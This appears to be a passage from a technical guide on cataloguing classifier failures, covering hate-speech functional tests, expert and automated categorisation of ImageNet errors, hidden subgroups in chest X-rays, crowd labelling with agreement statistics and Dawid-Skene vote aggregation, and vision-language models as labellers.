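| Hateful use of a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
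| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hate with spaces added between letters | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| All 3,728 texts | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The bottom row is almost useless because about 69% of the texts are hateful, and a program that always answered "hateful" would beat both copies of BERT. The individual rows can also mislead unless the reader compares hateful texts with their harmless counterparts. SiftNinja probably scored 96.2% on negated hate only because it usually answers "harmless", as it did for 91% of all the hateful texts.

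Perspective has the highest total and nearly the reverse problem. It caught almost all openly expressed hatred but flagged 96% of the sentences that negate it. The interviewees were right to worry about counter-speech, at least for three of the four classifiers. Another concern proved less serious. One interviewee said people avoid legal trouble by phrasing threats as statements about what "should" happen, but Perspective caught every such threat, and the two copies of BERT caught 91% and 84%. Interviews are a good source of things to test, but researchers still have to run the classifier to find out which ones it gets wrong.

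Even when there are 29 categories, some can be too broad. The first copy of BERT got 39.5% of the reclaimed slurs right, but nearly all its errors involved three words. It got none of the 47 uses of those words right, compared with 17 of 19 uses of a fourth word and all 15 uses of a fifth. A developer who added random examples of reclaimed slurs to the training data would therefore waste many of them.

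Röttger and colleagues suspect that the classifiers partly rely on keywords, for example by treating every slur as hateful. Their results fit this, but a test that only compares inputs with outputs can't establish the cause. There is better evidence that the training data matters, because the two copies of BERT share a design but fail differently. The first copy labelled only 35% of the template texts about women correctly, against 69% to 74% for the six other groups. The second copy did worst on texts about disabled people, labelling 37% correctly.

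The same categories still expose failures in newer systems. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that all three language models did worst on quoted counter-speech, with average error rates of 94% for Llama-3, 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hate expressed in coded language.

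The categories transfer less well to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the ten have no direct equivalent. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, and that it may have others that neither the interviewees nor earlier researchers thought of.

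### Categories drawn from errors: the ImageNet review

Experts can instead look at the mistakes first. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large Vision Transformer, made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers had listed several acceptable classes for many of the photographs, and a prediction counted as a mistake only if it matched no acceptable class.

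The five researchers served as the review panel. Nobody had previously assessed 221 of the 676 answers, so each panellist judged these as correct, wrong or unclear, and noted whether the original label was mistaken. They then discussed every image they disagreed on, and those in the minority could try to persuade the others. After the discussion they finalised their votes and took the majority view, or "unclear" if there was a tie.

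The discussion mattered because a single panellist sometimes found evidence that the others had missed. Some cases also required research. ViT-3B had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of taxis there, and found the same model and style of number plate, so they counted the answer as correct.

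The panel overturned 140 of the 221 new answers. It then re-examined the other 536 apparent mistakes, including those that an earlier panel had judged wrong, and overturned another 158. In total, 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear errors by the classifier, because its answer was right or debatable, or the original label was faulty.

For these judgements, the panel defined each class by the photographs that ImageNet files under it, even where these conflict with the dictionary. A picture of a single cake therefore counts as "bakery", since that class contains many cakes and no other class does. Bitterwolf and colleagues used dictionary definitions for NINCO, under which a cake is not a bakery, so the same photograph could be OOD by their approach but in-distribution by the panel's.

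The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories that they had formed while reviewing.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Confuses two similar classes | Wall clock labelled "sundial" | 242 | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, unlisted class | Labels an object outside the 1,000 classes as a similar class | Chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 54 | 14.3% |
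| Spurious correlation | Names an object that the surroundings suggest | Desk, mouse and screen labelled "desktop computer", with no computer visible | 52 | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | Misreads an unusual example of a known class | Odd-looking stove labelled "hamper" | 30 | 7.9% |

The scheme mixes the three kinds of category. "Fine-grained" describes the mistake, "spurious correlation" a presumed cause, and "non-prototypical" mainly the input. An odd-looking wall clock labelled "sundial" could count as either fine-grained or non-prototypical. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that some images could fit more than one category. The percentages therefore depend partly on which description the panel preferred, and 7.9% is probably an underestimate of the share of mistakes that involve an unusual-looking object.

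The panel also rated each mistake's severity separately from its category. A major mistake is one that a person who understands the class definitions would find obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, a similar breed of dog, is minor. The panel rated 40.7% of the mistakes that remained after the label corrections as major and the rest as minor.

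To see whether the categories suit another classifier, the panel repeated the review for a model called Greedy Soups and confirmed 249 of its 341 apparent mistakes. The shares were close to those in the table, with 69.1% fine-grained errors and 12.9% spurious correlations. The panel also reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's errors on a newer set of photographs and sorted the 53 it confirmed into the categories. It again found no significant difference, but 53 mistakes are too few to reveal a modest one.

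### ImageNet-M and the need to check labels

Vasudevan and colleagues used the major mistakes to build ImageNet-M, a set of 68 photographs on which a classifier should be able to score 100%. They kept a photograph if at least three of four chosen models made a major mistake on it. Three of those models got 9, 19 and 24 of the 68 right, and ViT-3B got none because every photograph came from its mistakes.

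The selection distorts comparisons between models, as adversarial filtering does. Most of the older networks tested, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of the 68 images right. AlexNet, from 2012, is far less accurate than ViT-3B on ordinary photographs but scores higher on ImageNet-M. Among strong models not used in the selection, a fine-tuned CoCa did well, with 42 right. A set this small is most useful for examining failures individually, and a developer can look at every image in an afternoon.

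Checking the labels before sorting matters more when a set contains only failures, because wrong labels are much more common among images that classifiers get "wrong". Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original ImageNet validation labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the images show nothing from the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-Hard collects images from several sources that a group of classifiers all failed on, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of them have a wrong label. Experts who sorted that set without checking the labels would spend over a third of their time explaining mistakes that the classifiers may not have made.

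### Hidden subgroups in medical images

In medicine, a single class often covers cases that look different and carry different risks. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of leaving these subgroups unlabelled in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A classifier can do badly on a small, dangerous subgroup while its average performance stays high, because the larger subgroups dominate the average.

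Their main example is pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that the cases it missed seldom showed a drain. He then labelled whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain. The AUROC here measures how well the network separates X-rays that show a pneumothorax from those that don't.

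| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Share of positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so most of the evidence for the overall 0.87 came from patients doctors had already treated. The network was much worse at finding pneumothoraces in patients without a drain, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

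"No drain" describes the input. The network presumably fails on these cases because it uses the drain as a sign of pneumothorax, but the figures above don't prove this, since cases with drains might also be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers better evidence by comparing confidence scores in two datasets. Networks were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, in both sexes, even on X-rays labelled as having no pneumothorax, where a larger air pocket can't explain the higher scores.

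Some of the labels may also be wrong. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from written reports, nobody verified them image by image, and some positive labels belong to X-rays taken after treatment. If the drain has already removed the air, the X-ray may no longer show a pneumothorax. Some of the network's answers on drained patients may therefore count as correct only because they match a wrong label.

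Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such subgroups. The first is to list them in advance and label them all, as HateCheck does for kinds of text. In their example, a network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones, missing about four of only 38. Listing subgroups in advance reveals failures only in those listed, and labelling takes a long time.

The second approach is to look through the errors for patterns, which is how the drains were found. It takes less work because experts label only the subgroups that seem worrying. But someone has to notice the pattern, and a rare subgroup with a few serious errors is easy to overlook.

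The third approach is to let software group the images and see whether any group has an unusually high error rate. The team clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. But the same method hardly separated the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays; metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

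*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering a network's internal features may miss some problems because training tends to remove from them variations that don't affect the label, such as differences between scanners. If the features then contain little trace of the scanner, clustering won't separate the images by scanner, even if one scanner causes many of the errors.

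Even when subgroups have names, there is a risk of blaming the wrong one for a classifier's failures, because patients with one feature often have others. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined mammogram classifiers and took this overlap into account. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, was still associated with more missed abnormalities after adjusting for breast density, race and age, while density and race had no significant association with them.

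### Automating the ImageNet categories

A panel of five put a great deal of work into reviewing 676 images, and the result covers only one classifier. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) replaces the panel with rules and applies them to 962 models. The software first removes answers that are acceptable because class definitions overlap or because the image shows several known objects. It then tries the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits.

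1. The error is fine-grained if the answer and a correct class belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 such groups by hand.
2. It is fine-grained with an unlisted class if the image appears to show something similar to the answer, but the best name for it is not an ImageNet class.
3. It is non-prototypical if Vasudevan's panel had put the image in that category.
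4. It is a spurious correlation if the answer and a correct class often appear together in other ImageNet images.
5. Anything left over is an unexplained "model failure".

The second rule is the most elaborate. For example, one photograph labelled "coral reef" shows two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, which are not an ImageNet class, and the classifier predicts "rock beauty", another reef fish. The software uses CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with captions, to find the ten most similar training images. All ten are labelled "rock beauty", so the software treats the photograph as showing something of that kind. It then collects possible names from WordNet, including some outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and uses CLIP to score how well each fits. The rule applies if the best-scoring name is outside the 1,000 classes.

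The fourth rule looks for any of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in more than one image. If a classifier labels an image of a ski mask and mountains "ski", the image fits the rule because skis often appear in such scenes. Fitting the rule doesn't show that the classifier relied on the mountains. The researchers could have tested this by covering the mountains and running the classifier again, but doing so for 962 models would be a large job.

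The table compares how the rules and the panel categorised ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. Each column shows how the software categorised the mistakes that the panel had assigned to one category.

| Software's category | Panel: fine-grained | Panel: unlisted class | Panel: non-prototypical | Panel: spurious correlation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 192 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 224 |
| Unlisted class | 15 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 49 |
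| Non-prototypical | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 10 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| Unexplained | 25 | 14 | 0 | 23 | 62 |
| All | 242 | 54 | 30 | 52 | 378 |

Peychev and colleagues set aside the 62 unexplained mistakes and report that the software agrees with the panel on 231 of the other 316 (73.1%). Because most of these mistakes are fine-grained, a program that put all 316 in that category would do almost as well, agreeing with the panel on 217 (68.7%).

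Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. With p_o = 0.731 and p_e = 0.519, kappa is 0.212/0.481, or about 0.44. The software therefore achieves a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

The panel and the software agree least on spurious correlations. The panel found 52 and the software found 31, but only 7 are in both sets. The software left 23 of the panel's 52 unexplained, presumably often because the answer and the correct class rarely appear together in ImageNet. The rule for non-prototypical images copies the panel's list, so its 12 matches are not independent evidence. It still misses 18 of the panel's 30, mostly because the fine-grained rule runs first and classifies 13 of them.

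Some of the disagreements may be the panel's fault. Peychev and colleagues looked at the 85 mistakes that their software and the panel had sorted differently, and found the panel's category clearly preferable for only 32. They were judging their own software, so they were probably generous to it. But their rules always sort the same mistake the same way, which a panel can't guarantee.

Across the 962 models, unexplained failures fell faster than errors overall as accuracy rose. Confusions between similar classes explained up to 88% of a model's errors on living things, compared with at most 50% on man-made objects. These two findings rest mainly on the fine-grained rule, which matches the panel well. The finding that spurious correlations explain up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects is much less secure, given the 7 matches out of 52.

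Only two of the models, ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, had expert categories to compare with, and both are very accurate. The rules may work less well on weaker models. The list of non-prototypical images contains only images that at least one of those two got wrong. If both classified an odd-looking whistle correctly, the software can never label a weaker model's mistake on that image as non-prototypical.

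### Testing a category scheme

Experts should test their categories on a sample of failures before sorting the whole catalogue. They could start by writing down the boundary of each category, with an example on either side. For example, "dark" might mean that a person needs to brighten the frame to read a road sign. A frame at dusk with legible signs would then not count.

The first version of the category boundaries will probably be wrong. Volkov and colleagues began with guidelines based on their earlier study of ImageNet's problems, and expected these and trained annotators to be enough. But questions kept arising, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and the team added attributes for toys and reflections partway through. They also stopped asking for every visible object, because the answer depended on how far an annotator zoomed in. Each change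 made earlier work out of date, so the annotators are going through the images again with the final guidelines. A trial on 50 or 100 entries would not catch every such question, but the ones it did catch would take less work to fix.

To test next whether experts agree, two people who did not write the scheme should sort the same entries separately and compare results before discussing them. Discussion, as in Vasudevan's panel, produces better labels but hides how much the panellists disagreed at first, so the catalogue should keep both the first and final votes. Kappa is a useful summary, but seeing which categories people confuse is more helpful. In the comparison with the software, 46 of the 85 disagreements involve spurious correlation, although the panel put only 29 of the 316 mistakes in that category. A category based on a presumed cause is hard to apply consistently when raters can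 see only the image and the answer.

The share of entries in "other" shows how much a scheme leaves out. For the automated rules, it was 16% (62/378). The panel had no "other" category, but its definition of spurious correlation also covers answers that are merely unlike the correct class, even without a suspicious background. Some of the 13.8% in that category may therefore be mistakes that nobody could explain. An "other" category would have kept them separate, and a group of similar entries within it would have suggested a category that the experts had missed.

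Finally, each category should suggest a remedy. The panel separated unlisted classes from other fine-grained mistakes because the remedy is different. A developer can train the classifier to expect new classes or to express doubt. For negated hate and counter-speech, Röttger and colleagues recommend adding training examples that resemble the failed tests, but warn that these could introduce new biases.

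The largest ImageNet category, "fine-grained", does badly on this test. It covers nearly two thirds of ViT-3B's mistakes, but a developer can't use it to decide which classes to work on. Vasudevan and colleagues looked for frequent confusions between classes, but most pairs occurred only once or twice, and the most common only five times. Collecting more pictures of a few classes would therefore fix only a small share of these mistakes.

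The chest-drain category suggests a clear remedy: test and train on data where drains and pneumothorax occur together less often. Getting such data can still take a lot of work. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes an experiment on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, which has no labels for drains. The researchers had to train a second classifier to find the drains, and kept only the X-rays with its highest-confidence predictions. They could then build a test set with equal numbers of X-rays for each combination of drain and disease.

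A category should be split if its failures need two unrelated remedies. The van's "dark" frames include some of streets at night and some taken with a half-stuck shutter. The night streets call for more training frames taken at night, while a mechanic needs to repair the shutter.

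## Labelling inputs and failures with a crowd

An expert panel can discuss a few hundred failures, but a catalogue with thousands of entries needs more people. Many curators use a crowd of people who answer short questions about many inputs, usually for pay and without special knowledge of the subject. Several people answer each question, and the curator combines their answers. Crowds answer some questions about an entry well and others badly, so it helps to ask each question separately.

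### Which questions suit untrained raters

Untrained raters can usually say what an input shows, as long as they have few options. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to have them choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet workers saw one proposed class at a time and said whether it was present. This question is easy to answer, but a wrong class can look plausible on its own. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) show a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". A worker who saw both names would probably have chosen the better one. Both papers therefore recommend giving raters a short list of candidate classes, which Beyer and colleagues limit to eight.

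Software can find the classifier's apparent errors, so raters are more useful for checking them. Beyer and colleagues showed raters predictions that had counted as mistakes, along with the supposedly correct labels and example images of the classes. The raters could answer "clear mistake", "not a mistake" or "undecidable". They judged a significant share of these predictions to be correct, and often chose "undecidable" for similar classes that only an expert could tell apart.

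The hardest question for raters is which category explains an error. Untrained raters can label a visible property such as "dark" if they have examples, but they can only guess at what caused the error. Even trained raters can agree less on finer judgements. In *AgroGround* (2026), two trained annotators of crop photographs agreed in 497 of 500 images on whether the target was present, a Cohen's kappa of 0.98, but kappa was only 0.75 on whether the largest area they marked covered more than half the image.

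### The CATS4ML contest

Google put two of these questions to a crowd on a large scale in CATS4ML, its open contest for photographs. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes the results. The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million images with labels supplied by a machine. Contestants searched for photographs that the machine might have got wrong, using 23 labels such as "bird", "muffin", "nurse" and "Thanksgiving". Ten people submitted 10,668 unique valid image-label pairs between January and April 2021.

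In the first task, 41 professional raters in the United States, India and Canada judged whether the label applied to the input. For the label "bird", they could answer "bird", "not bird" or "unable to tell". Each input-label pair received 19 judgements.

Two members of the research team then reviewed 2,035 pairs and drew up seven reasons for the models' errors: reliance on the background, an object outside its usual context, an atypical depiction, an artistic depiction, a similar shape, an ambiguous label, and poor image quality.

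In the second task, 56 different raters in the United States and India saw the image, the label and a machine's answer, and judged whether the machine was right. If they thought it was wrong, they chose a reason from the list or "other", and could add a second reason. Each of the 8,326 pairs in this task received 14 judgements. The team included a pair if the first group had disagreed substantially about it, or if at least one of six Google image classifiers had disagreed with the first group's majority.

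Answers to either task imply whether the label applies, so the team pooled them. A pair was a clear positive if at least 66% of raters said the label applied, a clear negative if at least 66% said it didn't, and ambiguous otherwise.

| Label | Pairs | Clear positive | Clear negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopsticks | 877 | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Graduation | 55 | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| Bird | 2,781 | 47% | 2% | 52% |
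| Thanksgiving | 94 | 10% | 7% | 83% |
| Coach | 215 | 4% | 9% | 87% |
| All 23 labels | 10,668 | 40.3% | 21.2% | 38.5% |

The trouble with "Thanksgiving" is understandable, since a photograph of a turkey dinner doesn't show the date. The result for "bird" is more surprising. The contestants were looking for difficult images, so these percentages are weak evidence about Open Images as a whole.

The team ran the six classifiers on the 6,564 clear pairs. All six were right on 27% of the pairs, and all six were wrong on 710 pairs (11%). The classifiers are all versions of one design, so their shared mistakes aren't surprising. The table shows the main reasons raters gave. A reason counts for a pair if at least a quarter of the raters chose it, and a pair can have several reasons.

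| Reason | Pairs that fooled two models | Pairs that fooled four | Pairs that fooled all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar shape | 15% | 31% | 55% |
| Atypical depiction | 59% | 48% | 33% |
| Reliance on background | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Other | 39% | 23% | 18% |

Each of the remaining reasons applied to fewer than 4% of the pairs that all six models got wrong. A similar shape typically explains a false alarm, such as a round object that a model labels as a muffin, while an atypical depiction explains a missed object. The rise of "similar shape" may therefore mean that the models share more false alarms than misses. These reasons are weak evidence about causes, because a reason needed only four of the 14 raters to count.

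The status of 35.8% of the 8,326 pairs changed between the two tasks. Only 15 pairs went from clear positive to clear negative or the reverse. Another 1,886 went from ambiguous to clear, and 1,078 from clear to ambiguous.

Parrish and colleagues conclude that slight changes in wording or presentation can change the result. For one photograph, 74% of the first group said there was no canoe, but 71% of the second group said there was one after seeing that the machine's answer was "yes". People didn't always agree with the machine. For a photograph of a bird, 63% of the first group were unable to tell, while 93% of the second group said "bird" although the machine's answer was "no".

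Chance also explains some of the changes. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would say a label applies. A random group of 19 would reach the 66% threshold about 67% of the time, and a random group of 14 about 58%. The pair would therefore change status about 47% of the time (0.67 × 0.42 + 0.33 × 0.58), even with identical wording. The second group also included no Canadians. The study can't separate these effects, but a curator can avoid the risk by asking what the input shows without revealing the classifier's answer.

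### Measuring agreement

Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the chance that two raters' answers about the same input differ. D_e is the expected disagreement, the chance that two answers drawn at random across all inputs differ. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers (*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, 2026), so it suits a catalogue whose entries have different numbers of votes.

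Suppose two raters mark 100 of the delivery van's frames as "artefact" or "no artefact". The table compares a batch where artefacts are common with one where they are rare.

| | Common artefacts | Rare artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "artefact" | 40 | 5 |
| Both say "no artefact" | 50 | 85 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.497 | 0.181 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

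In the first batch, 90 of the 200 answers are "artefact" and 110 are "no artefact", so D_e = 2 × 90 × 110 / (200 × 199) = 0.497. In the second batch, 180 of the 200 answers are "no artefact". Two people who gave that answer nearly every time would often agree even without looking at the frames, so 90% agreement is less impressive here.

Kappa is also sensitive to how common each answer is. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports 86% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.72, assuming that chance agreement is 50%. If chance agreement were 70%, kappa would be 0.53. A catalogue should therefore report how often raters gave each answer alongside any agreement score.

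In CATS4ML, alpha was about 0.47 for the first task and 0.20 for the second. In the first task, alpha was 0.57 among Indian raters, 0.53 among Americans and 0.38 among Canadians. Alpha was lower in the second task at least partly because the team had left out the pairs on which people agreed with one another and with all six models.

Oddly, the second task also produced fewer ambiguous pairs, 34% compared with 44% for the same pairs in the first. The answer "unable to tell" may explain this. If every rater chooses it, alpha treats the pair as perfect agreement, but the pair is ambiguous under the 66% rule. Alpha therefore can't be used to predict how many entries will end up with a clear label.

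A low alpha also doesn't show whether the annotators are careless or the inputs unclear. Showing people the same input twice can help distinguish these. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), which covers data-centre hardware, repeated images to the same annotator about 200 tasks later. Annotators who contradict their own earlier answers are guessing or inattentive, while those who are each consistent but disagree with each other probably understand the classes differently. In about half of the study's disagreements between annotators, one of them had answered "none". The line between "none" and the named classes also determines whether a catalogue's expected response is a label or an abstention, so the instructions should include examples on both sides of it.

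### Combining the votes

Majority voting takes the most common answer. It works well when raters are about equally good and make mistakes independently. If three raters are each right 70% of the time on a question with two answers, their majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

Crowd workers are rarely equally accurate. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists the error rates of 39 workers who each labelled 108 items in a two-class bird task. The average was 36%, but individual rates ranged from 11% to 68%. Reversing all of the worst worker's answers would have lowered that worker's error rate to 32%.

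The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. It has four steps:

1. Give each input a provisional probability for each class, such as its share of the votes.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct. Use them to estimate how common each class is, and how often each rater gives each answer when shown an input of each class.
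3. Use the estimates from step 2 to recalculate the probabilities for each input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities hardly change.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(class k | answers) = π_k × Π_j θ_j(a_j | k) / Σ_m [π_m × Π_j θ_j(a_j | m)]

Here π_k is the estimated share of inputs in class k, a_j is rater j's answer, and θ_j(a_j | k) is how often rater j gives that answer to inputs of class k. Π means multiplying over all raters, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes.

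Suppose two raters with 60% accuracy call a frame an artefact, and one with 90% accuracy says it isn't. Artefacts and clean frames are equally common, and each rater is equally accurate on both. If the frame has an artefact, the chance of these three answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability of an artefact is therefore

0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 20%

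although the majority says "artefact". It would take six raters with 60% accuracy to outweigh the one with 90%. If only one frame in ten had an artefact, the probability would fall to 2.7%.

Beyer and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene algorithm to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Six models proposed labels for each image. If they all agreed with the original label, the team kept it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each proposed label. The team compared the results with the labels that five computer vision experts gave to 256 images. Dawid-Skene did better than majority voting, which found 71.8% of the experts' labels (recall) and was correct for 90.8% of the labels it accepted (precision).

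They then discarded 3,163 images with no surviving label. Volkov and colleagues later counted only 1,886 images with no ImageNet class among the 50,000, so well over a thousand of the discarded images probably had a valid label that the models or raters had missed.

The Dawid-Skene algorithm assumes that, for inputs of a given class, raters make mistakes independently. If most raters share a misconception, it will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate that of anyone who labels correctly. Coordinated or hostile raters can exploit this. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), both majority voting and Dawid-Skene lost accuracy on six real datasets even when very few raters were adversaries. A curator can guard against both problems by including some inputs that an expert has already labelled.

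### When specialists are needed

A shared misconception can badly affect labels, as it has for images of wild animals. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 specialists, each with at least a graduate-level education in the relevant field, check all 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes. The specialists found that 12.3% of the images had the wrong label. The rate was 7% for birds but 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half the images were mislabelled.

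The worst class was the black-footed ferret, an endangered species that is active at night. Nearly all of its 50 photographs showed pet ferrets, most of them indoors. In the "centipede" class, 60% of the images were wrong, and most of these showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. Luccioni and Rolnick think the main cause was the inexperience of the photographers whose captions the image search relied on and of the members of the public who then confirmed the labels.

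More votes from the same public would not have fixed this, because most people don't know that there is more than one species of ferret. High agreement would even have made the wrong labels look reliable. The finding also casts doubt on Beyer and colleagues' decision to count the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater for animals, on the grounds that it indirectly drew on expert websites.

Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for similar classes. But experts can't make up for badly defined classes. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts found 11.5% of the classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, although a meerkat is a mongoose.

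To find out where specialists are needed, a curator can have one check a random sample of the entries on which the crowd agreed. With 100 entries from each group of classes, error rates of 7% and 27% would have margins of error of about 5 and 9 percentage points, so the difference would be obvious. The specialist could then take over the reptiles and leave most of the birds to the crowd. The curator could also train the crowd, as Gravity Spy trains its volunteers to classify artefacts in gravitational-wave recordings.

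### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can label images for much less than people charge, but the quality of the labels depends heavily on how the models are set up. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on detecting anatomical artefacts, such as distorted hands, in generated pictures of people. The models missed most of the artefacts when given only a list of what to look for.

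The team then built a system around the same models. It uses a separate prompt for each kind of artefact, zooms in on the relevant part of the picture, and supplies ten similar labelled examples. Software also rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that work best. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

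| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, full system | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple prompt | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full system | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The full system used up to 5,000 labelled images per benchmark, but F1 was still 0.74 with only 600. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better with a simple prompt, although Burgess and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4o.

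For comparison, ten people looked for hand artefacts in 600 of the images. Their majority vote had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.70, and the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.64. They disagreed most about small or blurred areas, partly hidden hands, artistic styles and crowded scenes. Burgess and colleagues conclude that their system performs well compared with people.

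F1 is a poor basis for that conclusion, because about two thirds of the images in these benchmarks contain an artefact. A program that always answered "artefact" would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.68 and an F1 of about 0.81, which is nearly the best system's F1. At that artefact rate, the Gemini system's precision and recall imply that it also flags roughly 60% of clean images. If only 1% of the van's frames had an artefact, about 98% of the frames flagged by a labeller with those error rates would be clean. A curator should therefore test a model on a sample with a realistic share of artefacts before relying on its labels.

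Models can also help people find errors in existing labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, studied about 1,500 difficult ImageNet images on which GPT-4o disagreed with labels from trained annotators. In a second pass, annotators saw GPT-4o's answer, another model's answer, the original ImageNet label and their team's earlier label, in random order and without knowing the source of each. They adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the existing label in about half the cases.

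Volkov and colleagues draw on this to argue that a model alone labels better than an untrained crowd, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. The second pass supports the claim that a model's suggestions help trained people, but it didn't include an untrained crowd. It also had no control group that looked again without suggestions, so some of the corrections may have come from the second look alone. Suggestions may also mislead annotators by nudging them towards certain labels, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge.

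Models seem less reliable at judging whether an apparent error is genuine. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the researchers sorted 127 apparent model errors into genuine errors and faulty or ambiguous questions. Their majority verdict matched GPT-5.4's on 88% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 84%. But the researchers called 84% of the errors genuine, so a program that always answered "genuine" would have matched them as often as Claude did. They judged the question to be at fault in 15.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 2.6% and Claude in 10.5%. The models' percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 127, so they may describe a larger set and not be directly comparable with the researchers' figure. If models do tend to accept the existing label, using them to check errors will leave some wrong labels in a catalogue.

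Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, propose saving people's time by sending them only the inputs on which models disagree. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses models instead of people at this stage. Three models label each image, and if they disagree, each receives the others' reasons and votes again. Three stronger models settle any remaining split by majority vote.

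Neither method catches an error that all the models make. Suppose two models agree on 800 of 1,000 entries and are both wrong on 40 of those. People who check only the other 200 entries won't see the 40 errors. Checking a random 100 of the 800 would turn up about five, enough to reveal the problem.

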